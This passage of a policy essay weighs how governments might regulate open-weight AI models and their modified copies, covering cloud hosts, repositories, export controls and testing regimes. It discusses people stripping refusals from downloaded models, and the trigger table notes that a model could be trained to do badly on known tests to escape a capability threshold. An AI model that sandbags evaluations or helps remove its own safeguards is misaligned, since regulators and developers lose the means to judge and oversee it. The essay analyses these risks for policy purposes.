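Regulators in other industries set duties in advance for the companies or people who take over a product later. Williams and colleagues describe several such systems and suggest how they might apply to modified AI models.

A company that wants to sell a generic drug must first show that the drug is equivalent to the original. In the United States, the FDA requires the same active ingredient, strength and form, among other things. The original manufacturer also has to report changes to its drug. In the EU and Britain, the manufacturer can notify regulators of a minor change but needs approval for any change that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness.

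Aviation regulators treat modifications in a similar way. A company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft to save fuel needs a supplemental certificate, for which it must test how the wingtips affect the whole aircraft. A very large change can require a new certificate, as if the aircraft were a new design. Under an equivalent rule, Harvey would have to test Tenet's safeguards as well as its legal work.

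Aviation rules also classify changes to aircraft by their effects, such as those on weight, balance and structural strength. The European Commission instead uses computation as its marker for modified AI models.

Under EU law, a company that sells ammonium nitrate, which can be used in bombs, must check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. European food companies must be able to name the business they bought a product from and the business they sold it to, so that regulators can trace a contaminated ingredient in both directions. A similar duty in AI would have required Cursor to record that its programming model came from Kimi K2.5.

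These systems work because the product has to go through someone who can block it. A pharmacy won't stock an unapproved generic, and an airline can't legally fly passengers on an uncertified aircraft. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, is in a comparable position because its customers could ask for proof of testing. But someone who removes the refusals from Llama 3.3 at home and uploads the result under a false name doesn't need anyone's approval.

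Checking buyers also works less well for a product that people can copy. A farmer who buys a sack of ammonium nitrate can use or resell it but can't make copies of it. The publisher of an open-weight model can check the first person who downloads it, but may not know who has it a week later.

### What made displacement large or small

How much activity moved depended partly on how good the alternative was. XVideos offered much the same free videos as Pornhub, and viewers showed no meaningful shift to obscure sites outside the top 25. For a homeowner, a conforming mortgage from a shadow bank was about as good as one from a bank. In AI, the quality of the alternative varies by task. Open-weight models already do much routine work well enough to replace closed ones, so a rule that makes closed models worse at that work should move many users. Open-weight models are months behind in hacking,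 so a rule covering only the newest abilities should shift little risk to them until they catch up.

Switching AI models is more like installing a VPN, which takes minutes, than moving a steelworks, which takes years. It is especially easy for software companies that use a gateway, because they can change models with a small edit to their code. Still, a tenth of all the viewing time disappeared even though free alternatives were one click away, so small obstacles do stop some people. Those people are presumably the least determined, and a ransomware gang with money at stake will put up with far more inconvenience than someone looking for a video.

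The cost of complying also mattered. Carbon permits were cheap and drove few factories out of Europe. Pornhub, by contrast, turned visitors away altogether, so the browsing study mostly measures the effect of that block rather than of an age check. Most current AI laws are also cheap to comply with, but the suspension of Claude Fable 5 was more like the Pornhub block.

Governments could sometimes later reach companies that had escaped their rules. Congress did so with large compounding pharmacies, and the border charge does so with foreign steel. Buchak and colleagues mention a proposal from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis to tax lending that moves to shadow banks when capital requirements rise, which would work roughly like the border charge. Governments could also reach shadow banks because many depended on government-backed companies to buy their loans.

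The EU's AI Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, much as a border charge does. But customs officers can inspect steel at a port, whereas no one inspects a model file that a European downloads from a foreign server. A government can fine Moonshot, Harvey, or a company that hosts their models, but it would have much more trouble penalizing someone who modifies a model anonymously.

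Regulating after the harm would also achieve less with open-weight models than it did with drugs. After the meningitis outbreak, investigators could trace the contaminated vials and get hospitals to stop using them, and the 2013 act still protected later patients although it came a year after the deaths. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so an equally prompt law on open weights could affect only later releases. Models already released would stay in circulation, and the law's main benefit would come as they fell behind newer ones.

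Hardware may be the main limit on displacement in AI. Jumbo mortgages are a loose but useful comparison, because shadow banks could easily make these loans but couldn't afford to hold many. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but its nearly three trillion weights take up about 1.5 terabytes even at half a byte each, almost 50 times the memory of a home computer with 32 gigabytes. Someone without suitable hardware can use a smaller model, which will usually be less capable, though small models keep improving.

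They can also rent the hardware. This limit is weaker than it was for the shadow banks, because a criminal needs the chips only for the hours an attack takes, while a jumbo lender has to tie up its money for years. But renting also means that someone without a data centre who wants to run the largest open-weight models usually has to deal with a company that has one.

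## Can cloud hosts and model repositories close the gap?

Few AI safety laws give hosts any duties. Most people who use a large open-weight model get it through a host, so a rule on hosts could affect models whose developers are abroad or can no longer recall them. How much the rule would achieve depends on what a host can see, which varies a good deal between kinds of host.

### What each kind of host can see and refuse

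A repository such as Hugging Face can inspect the files it stores and see which account uploaded them. It can delete a model or make people request access before downloading it. But once someone has downloaded the model, the repository can't see what they do with it. Hugging Face's terms let it remove material that breaks its rules, though it seems to act mainly after publication. Users re-uploaded thousands of the models that Civitai had banned.

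A cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft rents out computers and knows who pays for them, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. It generally doesn't inspect what customers run on them, and those with confidential data wouldn't want it to. It can turn a customer away or switch the machines off. Large cloud companies forbid illegal uses in their standard terms, but they can only stop the uses they find out about.

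A company that runs the model itself and sells the answers, as Fireworks does with Kimi K3, has much more control. It can read requests, filter replies and close accounts, almost as the developer of a closed model can. Outside China, it can largely decide for itself whether to do any of this. On its page for Kimi K3, Nvidia leaves safety testing for a particular use to whoever builds the model into a product.

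One company can play several of these roles. Hugging Face stores Qwen2.5-Coder and also ran it to answer requests from the Russian malware PROMPTSTEAL. That gave Hugging Face a chance to spot and block the requests. It would have had no such chance if the attackers had downloaded the model and run it on their own server.

### How much memory a model needs

Whether people need a host at all depends largely on the size of the model. To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit in the fast memory of the chips that run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's model card, and Moonshot stores most of them at 4 bits each. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the weights take up:

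2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

Accelerators, the chips that run large models, often have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Kimi K3 needs 1,400 gigabytes, so running it takes at least 18 chips of that size.

The real figure is a little higher. A technical summary of Moonshot AI's model lists several parts that aren't compressed to 4 bits, including the one that processes images. Users on Hugging Face report that the published files total 1.54 to 1.56 terabytes, which would fill 20 accelerators, not counting the model's working memory.

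Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more accelerators for efficiency, but this isn't a minimum. The developers of vLLM, a program for running models, say Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, which have more memory. The model uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, which makes it faster but doesn't save much memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

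The same arithmetic gives these figures for other models:

| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | 80-gigabyte accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model at 4 bits | 8 billion | 4 GB | 1, or an ordinary laptop |
| Kimi K2 Thinking at 4 bits | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 at 4 bits | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| Kimi K3, published files | 2.8 trillion | About 1,560 GB | 20 |
| Kimi K3 at 2.5 bits | 2.8 trillion | At least 875 GB | At least 11 |

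Rules for cloud hosts do not restrict small models, because a user can download one in minutes, then alter and run it at home without dealing with a host again.

Some private buyers could run even the large models on their own machines. InfoQ (2025) reported in November that the researcher Awni Hannun had run Kimi K2 Thinking on two desktop Macs at about 15 tokens a second. A Hugging Face user estimated that 16 small Nvidia desktop machines, enough to hold Kimi K3, would cost around $100,000 including networking. Nobody in that discussion had yet run the model this way, and users corrected several of one another's figures.

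Compression also reduces the hardware an attacker needs. The last row of the table corresponds roughly to QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a third-party version compressed to fit on a single server with eight accelerators of a larger type. Storing weights less precisely can make a model worse, so an attacker may give up some ability to run it on less hardware.

A price of $100,000 would stop most individuals, but not a state intelligence service or a ransomware gang that expects to earn more than that from one victim.

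### Customer identification, from 2021 to now

The oldest proposal for AI hosts would require cloud providers to check who their customers are, as banks have long had to do. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of American clouds. The order responded to foreign hackers renting American servers and had little to do with AI. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI added a second duty, to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

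In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that combined customer identity checks with the reporting of training runs. According to the law firm Baker Botts, American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records. BIS never finalised the rule, and in January 2025 Trump removed the basis for the reporting requirement by revoking Biden's executive order on AI.

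For a while, American export controls affected cloud providers mainly through restrictions on chips. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes May 2025 guidance that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a cloud would be used to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes. A Chinese company with an ordinary commercial purpose could still rent advanced chips in a third country.

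BIS restricted that too, in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until 18 January 2027. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies getting round existing chip restrictions by renting the chips remotely.

The rule requires a supplier to get a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must therefore ask foreign data centres who their customers are. If a data centre won't identify its customers, the supplier must assume that they include restricted companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers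 customers who train models on behalf of a restricted company, so using a front company doesn't avoid the licence requirement.

This is customer identification, but for a narrower purpose than the 2024 proposal, and with a high threshold. BIS measures computing power in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The limit is 12 million. Nvidia's H100 chip scores 15,832, a figure that Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know* takes from a research centre at Georgetown University, so the limit comes to:

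12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the licence-free limit at about 750 H100s. One copy of Kimi K3 fits on twenty, less than 3% of the limit, so a data centre could run 37 copies for Chinese customers without anyone needing a licence. If the 150 chips Harvey used for fine-tuning were H100s, a restricted company could do a job of that size using a fifth of the limit.

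The rule should make it harder for Chinese developers to train new models on rented American chips. It will hardly affect someone who rents a few chips to misuse an existing model, and it doesn't cover an American who does so.

The 2024 proposal would have identified more people, but only foreigners. Its reporting duty would have applied to large training runs, which aren't needed to remove a model's refusals. The fine-tuning job of 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP described earlier would take about 70 minutes on a single chip running at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

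### Removing dangerous models from repositories

None of the AI safety laws discussed here requires a repository to remove a dangerous model. MacCarthy argues for something close to such a duty. He opposes a general ban on open models, but thinks the government needs the power to ban any model that fails its safety review. He argues that such a ban could be enforced because people have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on a cloud like Amazon's, and American law can reach both.

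Someone would have to decide which models fail before a repository could have that duty. The framework for the American review was still secret in September, so Hugging Face has no public list of banned models to apply. A court might also treat a ban as a restriction on speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

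Copies are the larger practical difficulty. Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3 links to ModelScope, a Chinese repository, as well as Hugging Face, and Dell has its own page for the model. If Hugging Face deleted Moonshot's version, it would also have to find QuantTrio's. A repository can detect an exact copy by comparing file fingerprints, but compressing or fine-tuning the model changes the fingerprint.

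A model's size is less of a barrier to copying it than to running it. Downloading 1.56 terabytes takes about a day and a half on a home connection of 100 megabits a second. Storing and sharing that much data costs more, and QuantTrio asks for donations because large models are expensive to host. An anonymous volunteer might keep a small banned model online for years but give up on one the size of Kimi K3.

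A removal duty would work best if it applied before many people had the file, because later removal mostly affects people who don't yet have it. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can allow time for testing, and a repository could require a similar delay for any very large model.

### Export controls on weights

The developer's own servers are the one place where a government can still stop a model from spreading. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a place that a product has to pass through and where someone can stop it. The November rule uses chips as a chokepoint. Governments have also tried to control unpublished weights and access to closed models.

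The United States first tried to control weights with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted open-weight models. An article in Just Security defended the exemption, arguing that public information would probably get past partial limits and that such limits would reduce American influence.

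BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that this announcement was a rule. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the repeal covers "most of" the framework, so there is some doubt about whether it includes the category for closed weights.

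By then the government had already controlled access to AI models through an order to their developer. The order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026 also covered its more restricted model, Mythos 5. Lawfare describes the order as the first American export control on an AI model, as opposed to the chips that train it. The order was an unpublished letter, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, and in July Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions. Anthropic could comply within hours because it held the weights.

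China is considering controls on its own open-weight developers. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft that would require a licence to export the weights of advanced models. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, a model would count as advanced if it had at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, or ranked in the top ten on a recognised leaderboard. The draft would also ban the export of AI with especially strong hacking abilities.

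Kimi K3 is over the draft's size limit, but the draft exempts technology that is already public, so the rules would matter more for Moonshot's next model. Their effect could still be small, because open-source releases would qualify for "automatic" licences. Colville thinks the main question is whether these licences will be paperwork or a real means of control. The licensing rules were still a draft when comments closed on 15 November. Companies must already register covered exports with the Commerce Ministry before making them, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

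If China refused licences for the most dangerous models, that would probably limit the spread of open weights more than any American duty on hosts, since Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open models. But the draft could also favour Chinese clouds over American hosts like Fireworks. The Straits Times reports that running a covered model abroad would count as an export, and that licences could be automatic where the Chinese provider owns the servers. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies already give away the weights to sell the services around them.

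### What checks on customers would miss

A host that knows a customer's name may still know little about what the customer is doing. A security firm that trains a model to find software flaws and a criminal who does the same may rent the same chips and use similar data. Accidental damage to a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is even harder to catch, because it can be seen only in the finished model.

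A host could find out more by examining the data or testing the finished model. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can do both, since it runs the job. A cloud provider that only rents out machines would have to look inside them, and a law firm, such as one of Harvey's customers, could hardly allow that if they held its clients' documents. Even the milder American rule raises this problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that data centres may need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask.

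Identity checks are easier to justify than inspecting everyone's work because they intrude less on privacy. They might deter a criminal who doesn't want his name on the account, and they give the police a lead after an attack. But criminals use stolen identities, and the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic blames on its rivals suggest that determined customers are hard to keep out.

### Would users move to smaller hosts?

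A duty on only the largest hosts could itself push customers to smaller ones. Any company with enough chips can offer Kimi K3, and smaller clouds want the business. Before Moonshot published the weights, Hyperstack (2026), a smaller cloud, was telling customers how to prepare to run the model on its machines. If Amazon had to identify every customer and Hyperstack didn't, customers with something to hide would have a reason to choose Hyperstack, and some honest ones would go there to avoid the paperwork.

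The November rule deals with part of this. It applies to data centres of any size and counts linked sites together, so a cloud provider can't avoid it by dividing one cluster into several connected parts. But a customer could rent smaller amounts of computing power from unrelated companies. This isn't much use for training a huge model, which needs many chips working closely together, but it works well for running copies of a finished model, because each copy can answer requests separately.

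Foreign hosts are harder to deal with. MacCarthy considers offshore facilities and customers the real enforcement problem and hopes for cooperation with China. In the meantime, control over chips gives the United States some influence over foreign data centres, as long as they want American hardware. BIS has so far used that control to decide which companies get computing power, and the November rule doesn't address whether a data centre's customers are running a stripped copy of Kimi K3.

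After laws required pornography sites to check ages, about half of the viewing that complying sites lost moved to sites that ignored the law. The comparison is rough, but someone who uses an open-weight model through a gateway may be able to switch hosts just as easily. Switching is harder for a company like Harvey, which needs a reliable supplier and has clients who ask where their data goes.

### MacCarthy's reply

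MacCarthy argues that a ban would drive a model underground, where ordinary companies and users would find it as unattractive as stolen credit cards or anything else sold on the dark web. He doesn't claim that the ban would keep the model from everyone. Governments ban guns and pirated films even though some people get them anyway, and he thinks those bans still do good.

He is probably right that use would fall. Even the age-check laws reduced total viewing somewhat, and a banned version of Kimi K3 would be much harder to replace than a pornography site. Most people won't buy $100,000 of hardware, or trust an unknown foreign host with their credit card, to get a model with no safeguards. For harms that many people commit casually, such as making fake intimate images, fewer users should mean less harm. But those images need only a small model, so preventing them would depend mostly on the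 repositories, and cloud hosts could do little.

A ban would do much less to prevent a biological attack, because most of the danger may come from the few people who keep looking despite the ban, as with refusals that can be removed.

The lost users would also include defenders such as Hugging Face, which relied on GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. If the government had banned that model and Hugging Face had obeyed, it would have needed a different model during the attack, while an intruder who had already downloaded a copy of GLM-5.2 could have kept using it.

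## Which rules would reduce displacement, and at what cost?

Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model that can break into poorly defended computer networks. The next day an anonymous person alters the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and uploads the new version. A small American firm downloads that version, runs it on rented chips and sells access to anyone with a credit card. A customer uses it to attack a hospital.

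The publisher has every copy of the model until release and can't recall any afterwards. Nobody can find the person who altered the model. The host is easy to find, but it might not start selling access until months after the release. A rule therefore has to apply to the right company at the right time, and the main proposals differ a good deal in whether they would.

### The same tests for open and closed models

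MacCarthy argues that publishing a model's weights is a business decision and shouldn't excuse the developer from a safety review. Whatever reason a government has for checking closed models applies to open ones too. He wants Congress to make testing mandatory for both.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants much the same. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, he called for mandatory tests of whether "sufficiently capable" models pose dangers in hacking and biology or tend to act against their developers' intentions. He welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Tougher AI Regulations Beyond Transparency* reports that in June he compared advanced models to aircraft and said the government should be able to block the release of any model that fails testing.

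Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a ban might stop the small host, but its customer could switch to a host abroad.

Testing before release could prevent the attack on the hospital. If the model fails and its publisher keeps the weights private, the anonymous person has nothing to alter. But American law can't make a Chinese company submit its model for testing, so MacCarthy would make testing a condition of selling in the United States. That would affect Moonshot, which has American customers, but not a publisher that has none.

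It is also unclear what "the same tests" would measure. If officials test an open model as published, they will see refusals that someone can remove the next day. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. He is right, but officials still have to choose whether to test the model as published or with its safeguards removed.

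A fair test would probably examine each model in the most dangerous form that outsiders can get. For a closed model, that means the version behind the developer's filters, along with any fine-tuning the developer sells. For an open-weight model, it means a version with its refusals removed and perhaps some further training. The standard would be the same, but it would be harder for an open-weight model to meet.

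Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, objects that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours, The Straits Times reported in August. A law could reduce that problem by requiring testing but leaving the tests themselves to a body that can revise them quickly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed something like this, modelled on the industry body that supervises American stockbrokers. Companies would have a significant say in the reviews, so the largest closed developers could shape the tests for their open-weight competitors.

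### No special restrictions on open weights

By 3 August 2026, more than 270 companies and organisations, including Meta, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Fireworks, had signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter concedes that a developer can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But the signatories oppose "premature restrictions", which they think would reduce competition or drive development overseas.

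The signatories' best argument is that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. The hospital's security staff could run the original model on their own servers, without sending patient records to anyone, and might find the weakness before the attacker did. The signatories add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that a failure does more damage if everyone depends on the same few models.

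Amodei agrees with much of the letter but doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, long before a vaccine was ready. The letter's argument is much stronger for hacking than for biology.

Under this approach, no AI rule would apply to the publisher, the modifier or the host before the attack. Police could pursue the customer under ordinary hacking laws, and the hospital might try to sue the host. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Tying protections to demonstrated harms works better for closed models, because a developer can still fix or withdraw them after the first serious incident.

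The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. The signatories praise rigorous testing without saying whether the law should require it, and Amodei says he has never wanted a ban on open weights.

### Making publishers plan for modification

Williams and colleagues would start with the upstream developer, which usually has more money and expertise than the many people who modify its model. They recommend voluntary guidance for everyone in the chain. If governments regulate upstream developers, they think the rules should require those developers to reduce the risks of later modification. They would have governments impose direct duties on downstream developers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Those duties might include testing a modified model for new dangerous abilities and reporting incidents.

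The publisher in the hospital case would have to expect someone to remove its refusals. It could filter hazardous material from the training data, but filtering probably works less well for hacking than for biology, because breaking into software takes many of the same skills as writing it. The publisher might have to release a weaker model or keep the weights private. An American or European regulator would face the same difficulty as under MacCarthy's plan, because the publisher is in China.

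A downstream duty would legally apply to the anonymous modifier, but nobody could enforce it against them. It wouldn't apply to the host, which hasn't changed the model. It would do more good with a company like Harvey, which is identifiable, has customers, and could weaken a model's refusals by accident. Placing duties on both the original developer and the downstream specialist also avoids the backfiring that Laufer and colleagues predict when a weak rule covers only the specialist.

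Williams and colleagues see two drawbacks to relying on upstream developers. A developer held responsible for other people's modifications may forbid useful ones. And if its precautions fail, a regulator with no powers over downstream developers can't intervene directly.

### Responsibility that follows control

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing system Drupal, would match each party's duties to what it controls. In *Responsibility follows control*, on his website dri.es, he compares AI to driving, where manufacturers certify that their cars are safe, drivers need a licence, and a bar can lose its licence. A model's creator would be responsible for testing it and for the decision to release it. A repository would be responsible for showing where a file came from and checking that it is intact. A company that builds a product would be responsible for what the AI can access and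 do, and a user would be responsible for deliberate misuse.

This would reach the small American host. It decides who gets an account, what it records and which tools the model can use, so it could be at fault for selling a stripped model to strangers without checks. If the repository had labelled the file as an altered version, the host could hardly claim ignorance. But the anonymous modifier made one of the most important choices in the chain, and no regulator can hold that person responsible.

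Buytaert would block a release only with clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He adds that a restriction shouldn't "merely shift access to another country or distribution channel". This is a test for displacement, because a government would have to show that people couldn't simply use another model.

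Buytaert uses "catastrophic harm" to mean mass casualties or something comparable, so he would probably allow the model in the hospital case. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that level, though he expected one to. His standard of proof is demanding for an irreversible decision, since the clearest evidence that a model makes catastrophe easier might come only after a catastrophe has happened. A government could instead accept results from tests on a deliberately altered model, but it would need the power to demand those tests before release.

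### Penalties for particular models

A government can also make certain models illegal. In 2025 the British government proposed an offence covering AI models that someone has optimised to create child sexual abuse material, as Williams and colleagues note. Almost nobody has a good reason to make such a model, so banning it places little burden on honest developers. This kind of law can also apply regardless of how much computation was used, which matters because adding a small file to an ordinary image generator may be enough to make such a model.

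A law that covers supplying a model as well as making it can be enforced against a host or repository when the maker is anonymous. It can't remove copies from private computers, and police have to find the model before they can enforce the law.

The method doesn't extend easily to the hospital case. Whoever modified the model removed its refusals in general and didn't optimise it for one crime. Security teams also want models that will handle attack code, as Hugging Face's team did. A ban on every model "capable of hacking" would cover many tools defenders use, so the law would have to depend on intent or how carefully a company controls access.

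### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The Manhattan Institute wants American developers to publish more open-weight models. Competitors that coordinate can break antitrust law, so the leading American developers have asked Congress for a safe harbour that would let them cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation. The institute proposes that Congress grant it on the condition that developers who use it publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed an independent risk evaluation.

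Many businesses choose open weights because they want a cheap model they can run and adapt themselves. If a rule made closed models more expensive or less useful, those businesses could move to a tested American model. Some of the movement away from regulated models would then do little harm.

The exchange wouldn't stop the hospital attack, because it places no duties on the Chinese publisher or the host, and an anonymous person could strip the safeguards from an American model just as easily. It might also give attackers better models to start from. The institute acknowledges that releases would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developers' intellectual property, and it says the range of models that meet all three conditions may be narrow. A model in that range should add little to what attackers can already download. Developers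 could also decline the exchange if they valued their secrets more than the safe harbour.

### Where to draw the line

The table compares the main ways a regulator could decide which models and companies a rule covers, including the parameter count used in China's draft export rules.

| Trigger | Easiest way round it | Would it catch the stripped model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Distil a stronger model, or modify someone else's | Not if it counts only the modifier's own training |
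| Number of parameters | Build a slightly smaller model | Yes, if the original was large enough |
| Tested capability | Train the model to do badly on known tests | Yes, because it keeps most of its abilities |
| Company size | Publish through a small independent company | No |
| Number of users | Spread copies over many hosts and accounts | Probably not |
| Weakened safeguards | Stay anonymous | Yes |

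One advantage of using computation is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, so everyone knows early which models the rule covers. But distillation, as Amodei points out, uses computation more efficiently than training from scratch, so a distilled model may be more capable than one would expect from its computation.

A size limit is even easier to avoid. Under a limit of 2 trillion parameters, a developer planning a model with 2.1 trillion could avoid the rule by making it 5% smaller. A developer can't easily plan around the draft's leaderboard test, because a model's rank depends on how good its competitors are, but rank is a poor measure of danger. If every model improves, this year's eleventh-best may be more dangerous than last year's best.

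Tested capability comes closest to what governments care about. Regulators can make cheating harder by keeping some tests private and by fine-tuning the model themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This testing is expensive, and regulators get the results only once the developer has finished the model and wants to sell it.

A threshold based on company size protects start-ups from paperwork but would also exempt small companies that host models. A threshold based on the number of users suits harms that grow with an audience. A closed developer can at least count its accounts, but nobody can count the users of a model that people run at home. A user threshold would also miss a host with fifty customers, even though one of them may use a model to attack a hospital.

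Weakened safeguards are hard to disguise, because anyone with the original and altered weights can put the same hundred harmful requests to both models and compare the answers. But ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals a little, so a law would need a margin. A company whose model went from refusing 95 requests to refusing 93 would have no new duties, while one whose model refused only 10 would. The law would also need an exception for security firms that control access to their models. It would not cover modifications that make a model more capable without changing its refusals.

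No single trigger works for everyone in the hospital case. The amount of computation could determine which new models a developer has to test, and its further duties could depend on the test results. For modified models, comparing refusals is more useful, provided the duty falls on the companies that sell or host them as well as on whoever made the change.

### Small developers and large ones

Testing has fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If the required tests cost $200,000 per model, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.04% of it to test one model, while a start-up with $1 million would spend 20%.

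Imposing duties on every modified model would be expensive. According to the Manhattan Institute, Hugging Face lists 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Even at a hypothetical $1,000 each, testing them all would cost about $151 million, and most are presumably harmless. This is a good reason to limit these duties to models that modification has made clearly less safe or more dangerous.

If small companies can't afford to comply, customers will depend on fewer suppliers. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) says three providers already account for roughly 88% of the AI that American enterprises use through programming interfaces. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models, and the figure excludes companies that run a model on their own machines. Open weights have a much larger share on the gateways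 described earlier. Still, Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems at home and give other countries the lead in open ones.

Companies on both sides have money at stake. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that Meta's open models undercut its rivals without hurting its advertising business, and that Nvidia gains if many small developers need chips. It also says that Amodei's remedies, which include testing, chip controls and action against distillation, favour companies that already own a lot of computing power. These interests are a reason to let someone independent set the tests and thresholds, though they don't make either side wrong.

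### Research and foreign suppliers

Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works and how its safeguards fail. Nearly all the fine-tuning experiments described earlier would have been impossible without them. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Researchers would keep the copies they already had, so the damage would grow as those models fell behind newer ones. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release rather than just open or closed. One tier could give approved researchers a model that the public doesn't get. That would help university laboratories more than independent researchers, who may struggle to get approval.

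Since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese developers, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. If American rules discouraged open releases at home, businesses that wanted to run their own model would depend even more on China.

Their products might also become less safe. In a 2025 government test that the Manhattan Institute cites, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CNAS (2026) reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. Weak safeguards matter for an ordinary company that offers the standard version to its customers, though they matter little for the hospital attacker, who used a model with its safeguards removed.

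The Chinese supply may not last either. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring public release altogether. China had just proposed export controls when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* in October. The paper described the proposal as a sign that Beijing's longstanding support for open weights might be changing, and considered what losing the Chinese supply would mean for countries that want control over their own AI.

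The ministry says that foreigners could still use AI services through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. An Indian company that runs Qwen on its own servers could keep its current copy but might have to rent the next version from Alibaba, which would create the kind of dependence that many companies chose open weights to avoid.

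American restrictions have given foreign developers a selling point. The day after the government ordered limits on Claude Fable 5, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with a promise of borderless access, and the Japanese developer Sakana promoted a model as free from the risk of export controls. Lawfare treats both as responses to American policy. The order may well have influenced the advertising, but Z.ai must have started training GLM-5.2 before the government issued it.

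### Free speech

A US law requiring a licence to publish weights could conflict with the First Amendment, and older cases suggest what the protections Vagle wants might look like. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system, holding that a censor has to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove its case there. In 1999 a federal appeals court treated encryption source code as speech and rejected a licence requirement for exporting it, but the court later withdrew that decision so that more of its judges could rehear the case. Whether weights count as speech is a harder question, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another and nobody can read a model's weights that way.

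The remedy affects how serious this problem is. If officials can hold up a release indefinitely, a developer has a strong objection. A fixed testing period would be easier to defend, especially if the government had to go to court to extend it. A penalty for supplying a narrowly defined criminal model doesn't require developers to get permission in advance. In the hospital case, the Chinese publisher probably couldn't claim First Amendment rights for what it does abroad, but the American host and repository could challenge an order to remove the model.

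### An agreement with China

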